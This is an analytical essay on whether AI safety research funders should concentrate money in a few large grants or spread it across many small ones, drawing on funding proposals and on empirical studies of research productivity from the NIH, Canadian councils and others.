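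*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for treaties, including ones for a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" and a "Multinational AGI Consortium". Some supporters of these proposals argue that good research would attract technical experts to the bodies that oversee a treaty, which might otherwise struggle to hire anyone who understands the systems they inspect. This argument for concentration doesn't depend on how many papers each pound produces.

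European proposals tend towards the second meaning. *EU needs a CERN moment*, by the Brussels think tank ICFG, puts the cost of a world-class AI developer at €30–35 billion over three years, too much for any one European company or country. ICFG argues that European countries have spread their investments too thinly to build competitive models, and sums up its position as "bigger is better". Its proposed institute would have trustworthy AI as its core mission and pursue it through several research bets. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens likewise want talent, infrastructure and long-term public money in one centre, and warn against diluting the idea into scattered investments in computing.

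With €35 billion, ICFG's institute would spend more than six times as much each year as Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Much of the money would presumably go on building models, so the figure is a poor guide to what a centre purely for safety research would need.

Other people who care about AI safety doubt that a central institute would help much. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the bottleneck is enforcement rather than research, and that a European centre would become another developer, two or three generations behind the leaders. The paper sees more value in a joint project tied to a pause in AI development. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded open to that at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed to one, he said "I think so", and spoke of an old dream that developers would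 collaborate scientifically as human-level AI approached (exchange reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is sympathetic to the idea and blames its slow progress on the lack of a detailed plan. He says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the hardest part of such a plan is fitting it to the interests of companies and countries. It may also be hard to fit the plan to the science. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* notes that AI safety has no shared infrastructure and no shared goal comparable to sequencing the human genome. Particle physicists can usually agree on roughly what their next machine should do. Unless AI safety researchers first agreed on what a central institute should build, its director would decide for them.

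### Too few grantmakers

A funder with few grantmakers might also make large grants for that reason. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can vet the projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

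Muehlhauser uses this to recruit staff, but it can also be used to argue for large grants. Coefficient's main AI fund averaged $1.7 million per grant in 2025, and at that size one person could distribute $30 million in about 18 grants. At Manifund's average of $42,000, it would take more than 700 grants, or about three every working day for a year. One person could not investigate that many properly or help the recipients afterwards.

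The case for large grants is stronger for renewals than for new organisations. Muehlhauser says that finding a founder and helping to set up a new group takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and that Coefficient had to close an open call to make room for this work. A large grant to start an organisation may therefore use up scarce staff time.

One commenter on the post asked why SFF can hire part-time recommenders, give them a month or two, and move millions of dollars to reasonable groups. Muehlhauser replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient also tries to fill gaps that nobody has applied to work on, and that SFF's recommenders might have made different choices with more time. Another commenter asked why Coefficient did not investigate less. Funders can also delegate, as Coefficient did when it gave Resolution a small budget for grants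 to others. Money delegated this way is somewhat less concentrated by the time it reaches researchers.

### What would have to be true

Concentrating funding can produce more results even if a group's output grows more slowly than its grants. If a group's output responds to money with a constant elasticity, the return on an extra pound is the elasticity multiplied by the average return. Suppose a leading group produces four useful results per £1 million and has an elasticity of 0.5. Extra money then produces about two results per £1 million. A newer group that would produce one result from £1 million is the worse choice unless the leader's elasticity is below 0.25. The larger the gap in ability, the more sharply the leader's returns can diminish before the newer group becomes the better choice.

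The case for a few large grants would fail if extra money for well-funded groups regularly added less than the same money given to others. Showing only that papers per pound fall as grants grow wouldn't be enough, because that leaves out how much better the leading group was to begin with, and one decisive result could be worth more than all the other papers together.

Funders must also be able to recognise the best groups before paying them, and mistakes matter more when talent is very unequal. If one group in a hundred produces most of the value, a funder that backs four groups and misses that one misses most of the value. Coefficient and the governments behind LawZero seem to rely heavily on reputation. Bengio has a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Tsimerman a Fields Medal, but neither prize was for work on AI safety. Irving's record is more relevant because it includes early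 work on training models from human feedback, now a standard alignment technique. The case would weaken if expert ratings predicted later results poorly, or if groups that narrowly missed large grants did just as well with money from elsewhere.

The critical mass argument also assumes that useful safety work requires a large minimum grant. That is plausible for LawZero, which wants to train its own models, and less clear for Resolution, which plans no large training runs but wants to pay well and use a lot of AI. The assumption would be weaker if developers often adopted methods from small, cheap teams. Timaeus itself started with $143,000. The assumption would also be weaker if funders could buy the expensive parts once, such as a secure computing cluster, and share them among many small groups.

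## The case for many smaller grants

Most people who argue for smaller grants accept that some projects need large ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, do not dispute the impact of the Human Genome Project, but they object to giving elite researchers ever larger grants when the same money could support several more people. Jon Lorsch, who became director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that funds much basic biology, in 2013, takes a similar view. In AI safety, the managers of small funds tend to agree, and even Coefficient Giving accepts part of the argument.

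### More chances of a discovery

Fortin and Currie describe each grantee as an experiment. If nobody can predict which research will matter, a funder who runs more experiments is more likely to have one succeed. In *Jodi Nunnari's full interview with NIGMS Director Jon Lorsch* (2018), Lorsch compares this to the stock market, where an investor who can't predict the winners buys many different shares. One of his examples is restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. According to the American Society for Cell Biology's *Inside the Mind of NIGMS*, he credits them to a series of researchers following their own curiosity, whose work launched the biotechnology industry.

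A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument can be. A funder with £30 million could make ten grants of £3 million or sixty of £500,000. Suppose every project has a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough, whatever its size, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten large projects fail is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 18 per cent. The chance that all sixty small projects fail is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent, so the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 70 per cent.

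The weak point is the assumption that a £500,000 project is as likely to succeed as a £3 million one. The table keeps the ten large projects at a 2 per cent chance each, which gives an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and lowers the odds for the small ones.

| Chance of a breakthrough in each small project | Chance of at least one from 60 small projects |
|---|---|
| 2% | 70% |
| 1% | 45% |
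| 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.33% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

Sixty small grants lose their advantage over ten large ones if each small project's chance of success is about a third of 1 per cent, a sixth of a large project's. Each small grant is also a sixth of the size, so spreading the money works better whenever a project's odds fall proportionally less than its budget. This means the elasticity of odds with respect to budget must be below one. At an elasticity of 0.5, each small project would have about a 0.8 per cent chance, and the sixty together would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, about double that of the ten large grants.

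Spreading also helps much less if the projects all pursue the same idea. Suppose all sixty rely on one theory of how AI models learn, and the theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and if it is wrong, none of them can succeed. Each project's overall chance is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one breakthrough is only 20 per cent. Ten large projects on ten unrelated theories would do almost as well, at 18 per cent. If the funder divided the sixty grants equally among six unrelated theories with the same odds, the chance would be 57 per cent.

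Sixty grants, each with a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough, produce 1.2 breakthroughs on average however the funder divides them among theories. Variety therefore matters only if the first breakthrough is worth more than later ones, which is plausible for a safety method that every developer could adopt. Fortin and Currie compare variety in research to genetic variety, which makes it more likely that some members of a species will thrive in an unpredictable future.

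Their argument treats the differences between researchers as luck, but in their own data, researchers whose work had a large impact in one four-year period tended to have a large impact in the next. If a funder could use such records to find ten people with an 11 per cent chance of success each, ten large grants would do as well as sixty smaller ones to people with a 2 per cent chance each. So the case for spreading holds even if talent is unequal, as long as funders can't reliably find people with nearly six times the usual odds.

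### Managers and newcomers

Lorsch also thinks that very large groups use money less well. In "A Shared Responsibility", a 2015 post in NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity*, he argued that one person can supervise and train only a limited number of people. As a laboratory grows, its leader also spends more time on grant applications and administration. According to Aagaard and colleagues, the biochemist Bruce Alberts complained in 1985 that concentrated funding could turn the heads of big teams into "science managers". Lorsch makes an exception for applied projects such as clinical trials, which can need large teams. A dozen engineers stress-testing AI models may be more like a clinical trial team than a basic biology laboratory.

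Resolution hopes that AI systems will let an excellent researcher direct far more work, which would loosen this limit. But the same systems could let one person do what once took a small team, if the grant covers the cost of running them. It isn't obvious whether large or small groups would gain more.

Funding a big group also leaves less money for other researchers. Lorsch writes that if one investigator gets a third R01, the NIH's standard grant for a single project, another productive scientist loses "his only grant" or a newcomer can't start a laboratory. The NIH wants to support more investigators for similar reasons, and its *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a cap on grants per person.

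Newcomers have the most to lose from concentrated funding because they can't match the publication records of senior colleagues. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* estimates that the success rate of researchers' own proposals to the NIH fell from about 30 per cent in 2000 to 15 per cent 15 years later, while awards shifted towards senior investigators and safer projects. Alberts and colleagues argued in 2014 that low success rates make applicants, reviewers and funders conservative, because the competition favours people who can guarantee results. A funder that makes smaller grants can accept more proposals, which gives applicants less reason to avoid unusual ideas.

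Some newcomers to AI safety need little more than a salary. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written by a member of the Long-Term Future Fund's staff, estimates that $1 million paid for about ten years of one person's work. At that rate, the $108 million that Coefficient has firmly promised to Resolution would pay for more than a thousand person-years. This comparison exaggerates what small grants can do, because a stipend doesn't buy engineers, much computing or a good supervisor.

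Some of the fund's managers also set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) in December 2023. ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists people the managers supported early who, they say, later made significant contributions. One is David Krueger, who received start-up money to cover computing for an alignment group at the University of Cambridge. The managers chose which grantees to list, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate.

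### Blind spots of a dominant funder

Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, and a funder who supplies most of the money can leave a good approach unfunded by misjudging it. Coefficient Giving, for example, admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as its main donors' marginal grants, partly because many of its top grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere.

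In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that dependence on one funder also changes how grantees behave. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He also argues that a single organisation is unlikely to be good at judging both $100 million and $100,000 grants, because they call for different timelines and risk tolerance. Lewars runs an advisory business for major donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

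This is an argument for more funders, which isn't the same as more grants. If Coefficient divided Resolution's money among 300 researchers, its staff would still choose all 300, and any mistaken belief they held could affect every choice. More funders don't guarantee more variety either. Aagaard's *Time to break concentration* describes nearly 20,000 grants from 15 of Denmark's largest research funders between 2004 and 2016. A fifth of the country's researchers received almost 90 per cent of the money. Aagaard suspects that funders concentrate money unintentionally when they define excellence in the same way and don't check what the others have funded.

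Having many funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, which Lewars calls the most worrying objection to his view. Such a project needs only one backer, however many other funders reject it, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the project, the risk is 10 per cent with one funder, 41 per cent with five independent funders and 79 per cent with fifteen. The same arithmetic applies to breakthroughs. Lewars answers that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that they could compare notes. But funders who compare notes may also start to share blind spots. They could limit that by exchanging warnings about possible harm but not opinions on which proposals are best.

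### Criticism from outside the companies

AI companies pay for much of the technical work on AI safety, and their employees may find it hard to say publicly that an employer is being reckless. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have incentives to play down catastrophic risks and to prefer solutions that help their finances. Researchers with other funding may be more comfortable contradicting them. The Long-Term Future Fund staff member says some people outside the companies may also hold back criticism because they hope to be hired.

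ARM Fund also expects companies to study topics that suit their strengths, such as tests of dangerous capabilities in large models. It thinks they neglect alignment theory, interpretability of small models, and adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when someone tries to trick it. Academics and small nonprofits can do much of this work cheaply, and companies have adopted some of their methods. ARM Fund wrote this soon after the Frontier Model Forum announced its safety fund in late 2023, so companies may neglect different topics now. OpenAI has since given a similar reason for contributing to the Alignment Project, saying that no single organisation can make artificial general intelligence safe.

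These are good reasons to pay for work outside the companies, but a large grant can do that too. Redwood Research was relying on its large Coefficient grant when OpenAI asked it to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two researchers from METR, an evaluation nonprofit. OpenAI would have been less likely to give that access to a graduate student on a $50,000 stipend.

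Spreading funding supports more than one critic. If Redwood were the only outside group able to investigate, no other outside group could correct its mistakes or make up for any reluctance to offend OpenAI. However, a company that picks its own investigators could use a longer list to find a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes avoiding this by having a pooled fund, rather than the companies, choose and pay the assessors.

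An outside grant of any size may still come from people with a stake in AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It gives no funder editorial control, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

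Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that such rules are enough. He maps the links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Staff move among all three, and billionaires who invest in the companies fund the charities. He asks how people would react if a charity backed by oil money paid for the inspectors of oil companies. His map doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding, and he says he is also concerned about whether the public can trust evaluators. Many small grants from the same donors wouldn't remove that concern, but money from governments or donors with no AI shares might.

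### How thinly the money can go

Spreading funding stops working when grants become too small to support the research. Aagaard believes most countries concentrate research money too much, but he also thinks it can be spread too thinly. Lorsch wanted both more grantees and larger typical grants. NIGMS moved more than $100 million out of large programmes, many of them research centres, into grants for projects researchers proposed themselves. Lorsch also planned a new type of award with a median of $250,000 a year, about $50,000 above the institute's average R01. Both changes took money from the largest grants without making the smallest ones smaller.

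The funder also needs enough staff, or other people it trusts, to choose among many applicants, and Coefficient already has too few grantmakers. Most importantly, there must be enough good applicants. Hundreds of people applied to the Alignment Project, which is encouraging, but a researcher with a plausible plan may still need a mentor, which a small grant can't provide.

### The charge of mediocrity

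The common objection is that a funder who makes more grants has to accept weaker proposals. Nunnari, then president of the American Society for Cell Biology, raised it in the 2018 interview, saying it would be better to train people to throw more strikes than to widen home plate. Lorsch replied that big discoveries come from unexpected places. When Nunnari asked how many come from expected ones, Lorsch gave no figure but described a study that traced the research behind a couple of drugs and found thousands of contributing scientists, over almost a century in one case. The study supports his case only slightly, because tracing a success backwards can identify everyone who contributed, but not whether the drug would have arrived just as soon with half of them.

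His better answer is that a third or fourth grant to someone already well funded might achieve less than a grant to a project that would otherwise be rejected. NIGMS was funding about 30 per cent of applications and still turning away work that reviewers considered highly meritorious. In AI safety, the best test is the 41 shortlisted projects that the Alignment Project turned down. If most of them were rejected only because the money ran out, UK AISI could have funded more people with little loss of quality.

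In a field with heavy-tailed outcomes, one important result can also justify funding dozens of forgettable projects. But weak safety research takes up the time of scarce mentors as well as grant money, and a poor evaluation could wrongly reassure a developer that a dangerous model is safe. Lorsch's ideal guards against some of this by setting a minimum standard. He would fund everyone whom both the reviewers and his staff judge worthwhile, with enough money to achieve something significant.

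## Whether larger grants buy proportionally more research

Researchers can check Lorsch's claim that a third grant achieves less than a first, because funders publish their awards and databases record who wrote which papers. Aagaard and colleagues reviewed such attempts. They screened 3,567 articles and kept 92 about concentrating or spreading money among individuals and groups. Many offer only opinion or theory, but 24 compare funding with performance, and 19 of those examine grant size.

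In 17 of the 19 studies, researchers with larger grants did no better, did worse, or gained less from extra money once their grants passed a certain size. In the other two, better funding went with considerably better results. Katz and Matter (2017) found that the best-funded holders of NIH research grants published considerably more papers, in better journals, and collected more citations. Yan and colleagues (2018) found that better-funded papers in seven scientific and medical disciplines had considerably more citations. Neither study tested whether the gains shrank as funding rose, so both results are consistent with diminishing returns. For example, a researcher with ten times the money might publish only three times as many papers.

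The score of 17 to 2 also makes the evidence look more settled than it is. The 17 include two blog posts by the same NIH official about the same group of grantees. At least six of the 17 are based on NIH grants, and Michael Lauer of the NIH is an author of four. The results also differ on how fast returns diminish. Gallo and colleagues sorted 227 biology projects into nine funding levels and found no significant difference in citations per project, so the extra money apparently bought no more citations. Danthi and colleagues compared 458 ordinary heart, lung and blood grants with 165 smaller ones that the NIH funded with economic stimulus money. The two kinds had about the same citation impact per million dollars, so a funder interested only in citations would have had little reason to prefer either. Both results count towards the 17, although only Gallo's is a reason to avoid large grants.

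Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of biomedical and health research and were more cautious, advising funders to decide case by case. Studies of whole universities and institutes more often found that larger ones were more productive, while studies of single laboratories and projects were fewer and gave mixed results. The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, because Aagaard and colleagues left out institutions. A large university might do more research per pound because its departments share equipment, even if a large grant to one of its professors buys no more research per pound than a small one.

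### How researchers measure returns

Most of the statistical work consists of estimating an elasticity. Fortin and Currie write the relationship as *I* = *aF*ᵇ, where *I* is a researcher's impact, *F* is funding, and *a* and *b* are constants. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log *I* = log *a* + *b* log *F*, whose slope *b* is the elasticity. Impact per pound falls as grants grow if *b* is below one, stays the same if it equals one, and rises if it is above one.

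If the elasticity of research output with respect to funding is 0.5, doubling one group's grant increases its output by only about 41 per cent. Giving the same sum to a second, similar group would double the total, but funders rarely choose between similar groups.

### Two Canadian studies

Fortin and Currie studied 374 researchers in animal biology, chemistry, or ecology and evolution who won grants in 2002 from Canada's natural sciences and engineering council, NSERC. They added up each researcher's NSERC money over four years and compared it with four measures of impact: papers published, total citations, citations to the most cited paper, and the number of papers among roughly the top 5 per cent in the field. Funding explained between 3 and 28 per cent of the differences in impact between researchers.

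They conclude that impact generally rises more slowly than funding. This is well supported for the number of highly cited papers, where the elasticity was between 0.22 and 0.43, and for the number of papers in ecology and animal biology, where it was about 0.4. The evidence on total citations is weaker. The elasticity was 0.73 in ecology, 0.76 in animal biology and 1.14 in chemistry, and they could not statistically rule out a value of one in any of the three fields. The data on chemists' citations give no reason to prefer small grants.

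Fortin and Currie's comparison of one large grant with two small ones is more persuasive. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding should attract 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of a researcher with average funding. But researchers with the same funding differ widely, so a funder who backs two of them has two chances of finding an unusually good one. When Fortin and Currie allowed for this, the better-funded researcher's best paper had 14 per cent fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from a random pair who each had half as much money. The pair also produced more highly cited papers, by 20 per cent.

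*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covers all 12,720 university researchers in Quebec outside the arts and humanities. Its data include C$8.1 billion in grants from more than 900 organisations between 1998 and 2012, and capture far more of each person's funding than Fortin and Currie's data did. It also cites an American study of 720 bioscientists by Nag and colleagues, in which a 10 per cent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 per cent more papers.

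The table shows some of the estimates and what each would mean if the money doubled.

| Study | Researchers | Measure | Elasticity | Doubling the money adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortin and Currie | Ecology and evolution | Papers | 0.39 | 31% |
| Fortin and Currie | Chemistry | Papers | 0.84 | 79% |
| Fortin and Currie | Chemistry | Citations | 1.14 | 120% |
| Fortin and Currie | Chemistry | Highly cited papers | 0.22 | 16% |
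| Nag and colleagues | American bioscience | Papers | 0.75 | 68% |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Health, everyone | Papers | 0.25 | 19% |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Health, without outliers | Papers | 0.40 | 32% |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Natural sciences and engineering, everyone | Papers | 0.32 | 25% |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Natural sciences and engineering, without outliers | Papers | 0.92 | 90% |

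The Quebec estimates change a lot when the researchers remove outliers, the people who shift the fitted line most. Across all fields and measures, the elasticities range from 0.08 to 0.32 with everyone included and from 0.27 to 1.22 without the outliers.

Neither set is very reliable. The full data include about 2,600 people with no grants at all. Zero has no logarithm, so a small number presumably replaced it, and the choice of number can change the slope. Removing outliers drops the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, who are the people the argument about concentration concerns.

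Mongeon and colleagues also treat average citations per paper as a separate output. A researcher's total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper, so the funding elasticities of the two roughly add. In health, without outliers, the sum is about 0.7, which still means diminishing returns. In natural sciences and engineering it is about 1.8, which implies that doubling the money would multiply citations by about three and a half. That is hard to believe, and it probably reflects how the regression handles people with no grants or papers more than the effect of funding in those fields.

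The study's simplest result avoids most of these problems. The 20 best-funded researchers in each field received far more money than their colleagues. They also published more, but not in proportion to their funding.

| Field | Money, compared with other researchers | Papers, compared with other researchers | Money per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 27 times | 6 times | 4.5 times |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 40 times | 5 times | 8 times |
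| Social sciences | 32 times | 19 times | 1.7 times |

Fitting the formula above to these figures gives elasticities of about 0.54, 0.44 and 0.85. Better papers don't make up the difference, at least in engineering and the natural sciences, where the top 20 had slightly fewer citations per paper than their colleagues, though in health they had 68 per cent more.

Mongeon and colleagues looked up the top 20 online and found that most were older researchers with administrative jobs, and many of those in natural sciences and engineering were deans or heads of department. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that such people may lend their names to applications while their co-applicants do the research. If so, the study credits part of the money to the administrator and some of the papers to a colleague, which makes large grants look less productive than they are and funding look more concentrated than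 it is.

### Thresholds at the NIH

Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, linked the papers of 2,938 researchers to their NIH grants (NIGMS 2010). The median researcher had $220,000 a year and published six papers in about three and a half years. Across funding bands, the median number of papers and the average impact factor of the journals both rose with funding until about $700,000 a year, then fell. Berg advised some scepticism about the results, partly because they left out all non-NIH funding.

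Two months later, NIGMS published a second graph with a dot for each researcher. The correlation between funding and papers was only 0.14, so funding accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in output. Larger grants could still have produced more papers on average, even though some researchers with $200,000 published far more than others with $600,000. The correlation measures how widely the dots scatter, while the number of extra papers per dollar depends on the slope.

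Lauer and colleagues later extended the work to 71,936 NIH researchers. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, uses their results to argue that the return on an extra dollar is highest at about $400,000 a year per researcher, and is 25 to 40 per cent as high at $200,000 and at $800,000. Wahls also cites an estimate that a researcher's first R01 produces about five papers, while a third R01 adds about one more.

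If an extra dollar produces more research at $400,000 than at $200,000, then small grants are inefficient too. Wahls thinks researchers with less than the most efficient level of funding lack a critical mass of staff, and proposes both a minimum and a maximum amount of funding for each researcher.

However, the best size for a grant is larger than the size at which an extra dollar achieves most. Suppose a researcher's first $200,000 produces one result, the second produces four, the third produces three and the fourth produces one. The second $200,000 has the highest return, so the sweet spot in Wahls's sense is $400,000. But a $400,000 grant produces five results, or 2.5 per $200,000, while a $600,000 grant produces eight, or about 2.7 per $200,000. A funder with a fixed budget and equally good applicants would therefore get more results from $600,000 grants. In general, the best size is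 where the return on an extra dollar has fallen to equal the average return per dollar. The best size for the NIH is therefore probably above $400,000, though the returns at $800,000 suggest that it isn't far above.

Doyle and colleagues studied 1,755 R01 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health and found a much higher threshold, with returns diminishing above about $4.5 million. Much of the gap comes from different units. Doyle's figure is for a whole grant, which would be $900,000 a year if it lasted five years. Berg's $700,000 a year covers only direct costs, meaning the research itself. Wahls estimates that the NIH pays about another 50 cents in overheads for each dollar of direct costs, which would raise Berg's peak to about $1 million. On that basis Berg and Doyle roughly agree. Wahls's own figure of $400,000 already includes overheads and is still lower, but it marks where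 returns start to diminish rather than where output stops growing.

Doyle and colleagues also found that small grants were among the best predictors of citations per million dollars. This is partly because the measure divides by grant size. If two projects each produce one well-cited paper that the researchers would have written anyway, the smaller grant scores higher.

### Research chairs and centres of excellence

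Many governments concentrate money by naming a few outstanding people or centres. Fedderke and Goldschmidt (2015) compared holders of South Africa's research chairs with researchers who had no chair but whose records gave them a similar estimated chance of winning one. The chair holders published somewhat more and had somewhat more citations, but each extra paper cost 22 times as much as a paper from a matched researcher, and each extra citation cost 32 times as much.

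The study covers only 2009 to 2012, so it may have missed work that took longer to appear. But it found a 22-fold difference in cost per paper, so even if the chairs eventually produced five times as many extra papers as the study counted, each would still cost more than four times as much as a paper from a matched colleague.

Evidence on centres of excellence is more mixed. Ida and Fukuzawa (2013) studied 374 Japanese research teams and found that teams in centres published more in four of eight fields. Langfeldt and colleagues (2015) compared twelve Scandinavian centres with their own records from the five years before the award. Groups that were already among the best gained less from the money than less recognised groups, which counts against the usual practice of choosing the best groups as centres.

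Shibayama (2011) found that Japan's national research grant money was more unequally divided among researchers than papers were, which is evidence against Hicks and Katz's argument that funders divide money too evenly. Hicks and Katz could still be right about other countries, or about citations, which are more unequally distributed than papers.

### Which way the errors run

Nearly all of these studies compare researchers' funding with their publications, so something else could explain the pattern. When the NIH cited several of them in its 2026 proposal to limit grants per researcher, Good Science Project objected that they show only correlation. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't necessarily support large grants, since some errors exaggerate the value of extra money and others understate it.

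The most obvious source of error in these studies is that funders try to give more money to better researchers, who would publish more whatever they received. Some of the measured gain is therefore due to talent rather than money, and the true elasticity of output with respect to funding is lower than the measured one. Fortin and Currie provide some evidence for this, finding that researchers whose funding rose from one four-year period to the next did not predictably publish more in the second.

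Differences in cost between subjects cause the opposite error. A researcher who runs clinical trials needs more money per paper than one who works with yeast, so a study that pools them will find that large grants produce fewer papers per dollar, even though a smaller grant would not make the trials cheaper.

A study that omits some of researchers' income can also underestimate the value of money. This happens whenever the omitted income rises less than in proportion to the grant. Fortin and Currie are therefore not quite right to argue that other income would change their conclusion only if people with small NSERC grants tended to have more of it. Suppose two researchers each receive C$100,000 a year from a source that the study misses, and one has C$20,000 from NSERC while the other has C$40,000. The second seems to have twice as much money but has only 17 per cent more. If output is exactly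 proportional to total income, the second will publish 17 per cent more papers, and the study will report an elasticity of about 0.22 when the true figure is one.

Some of the researchers Fortin and Currie studied also held grants from Canada's health research council, which are typically much larger, and those researchers had no more impact than the rest. The Quebec study includes grants from all sources, and the top 20 there still published far fewer papers per dollar. Uncounted funding therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain why Fortin and Currie's estimates for some measures are so low.

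Spending on equipment is mostly missing from both Canadian studies. Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had an infrastructure grant, and the Quebec study left such grants out. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, which sets out both sides of the debate, gives the need for telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases as a leading reason to concentrate money. The elasticities describe what happens when a funder pays for more staff and supplies, not when it buys a machine that nobody could otherwise use.

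Papers and citations are also poor measures of what funders want. Aagaard and colleagues suspect this makes their conclusion conservative, because citation counts undervalue unusual work and spreading money encourages it. The bias could also run the other way, if secure money lets a group spend years on a hard problem and publish little. Mongeon and colleagues say their results don't support the claim that spreading money more evenly would be better for society.

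### Studies closer to cause and effect

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one comes closer to measuring the grant's effect. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) makes this comparison using NIH review scores and data on all applications for standard research grants and postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000.

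The average research grant was worth $1.7 million. Winning one led to about 1.2 more papers over the next five years, on top of the 14 an unsuccessful applicant typically published, an increase of about 7 per cent. The effect roughly doubled over ten years. The published version, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), reports the same 7 per cent. Taken at face value, each extra paper in the first five years cost about $1.4 million.

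Much of the explanation is probably that losing applicants found money elsewhere. Their papers were just as likely as winners' papers to acknowledge at least one funder, and the average paper listed between two and three. Some applicants also improved their proposals and reapplied. Jacob and Lefgren therefore measured the difference between an NIH grant and the next best option, rather than between a grant and nothing. If the NIH had halved its budget, the next best option would have become much harder to find.

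Their result for fellowships bears most directly on grant size. A postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one more paper in five years, or about 20 per cent more. In 2003 it paid a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000 a year for up to three years, plus a payment to the host institution. So the NIH got roughly the same number of extra papers from a fellowship as from a research grant that cost perhaps ten times as much. The two groups are very different, though, and a postdoctoral researcher who doesn't get a fellowship may have fewer other sources of funding than an established professor who doesn't get a grant.

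These results weaken a calculation that supporters of smaller grants often use. Wahls compares five papers from a first R01 with one from a third, and concludes that about 80 per cent of the money in third grants would do more good elsewhere. But five papers is the average output with a first grant, and the researcher might have written many of them anyway. Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant leads to about one extra paper for an applicant near the cut-off, who is the person most likely to receive the transferred money. By that measure, moving a third grant to the next applicant in line might add no papers. That comparison is also unfair, because nobody has measured the causal effect of a third grant, and its one extra paper may partly reflect work that would have happened without it.

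More recent work on education research shows the same limited gain. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* 

is a 2026 study of education grants from the US National Science Foundation. It compares the change in funded scholars' output with the change among scholars without grants over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Funded scholars published more afterwards in all four of the foundation's education divisions, but their papers did not attract more citations on average or appear in more highly cited journals.

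Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit, points the other way. The institute appoints outstanding life scientists for renewable multi-year terms, lets them change direction, and is patient with early failure, whereas an NIH R01 grant pays for a specific project for up to five years. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two systems, MIT News reported. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, they studied 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and followed them until 2006. They compared this group with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held the NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects.

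In the version published in 2011, the Howard Hughes investigators produced about 39 per cent more papers than the prize winners, and 96 per cent more among the most-cited 1 per cent. The gain was largest among the most influential papers, which matter most if outcomes are heavy-tailed. The investigators also took up new keywords more often, a sign that they were moving into new topics.

This is the best evidence that generous support for a few people can work well, but it doesn't show that the size of the grant was responsible. The grants combined money, long terms and freedom, and the comparison scientists were already successful and well funded. A funder could copy the long terms and the tolerance for failure while making many modest grants. The institute may also have picked people whose promise didn't show in their records, in which case part of the gain came from choosing well. South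 Africa's chairs also gave eminent people generous support but produced much smaller gains, so generous support alone doesn't seem to be enough.

### Asking researchers how productive they are

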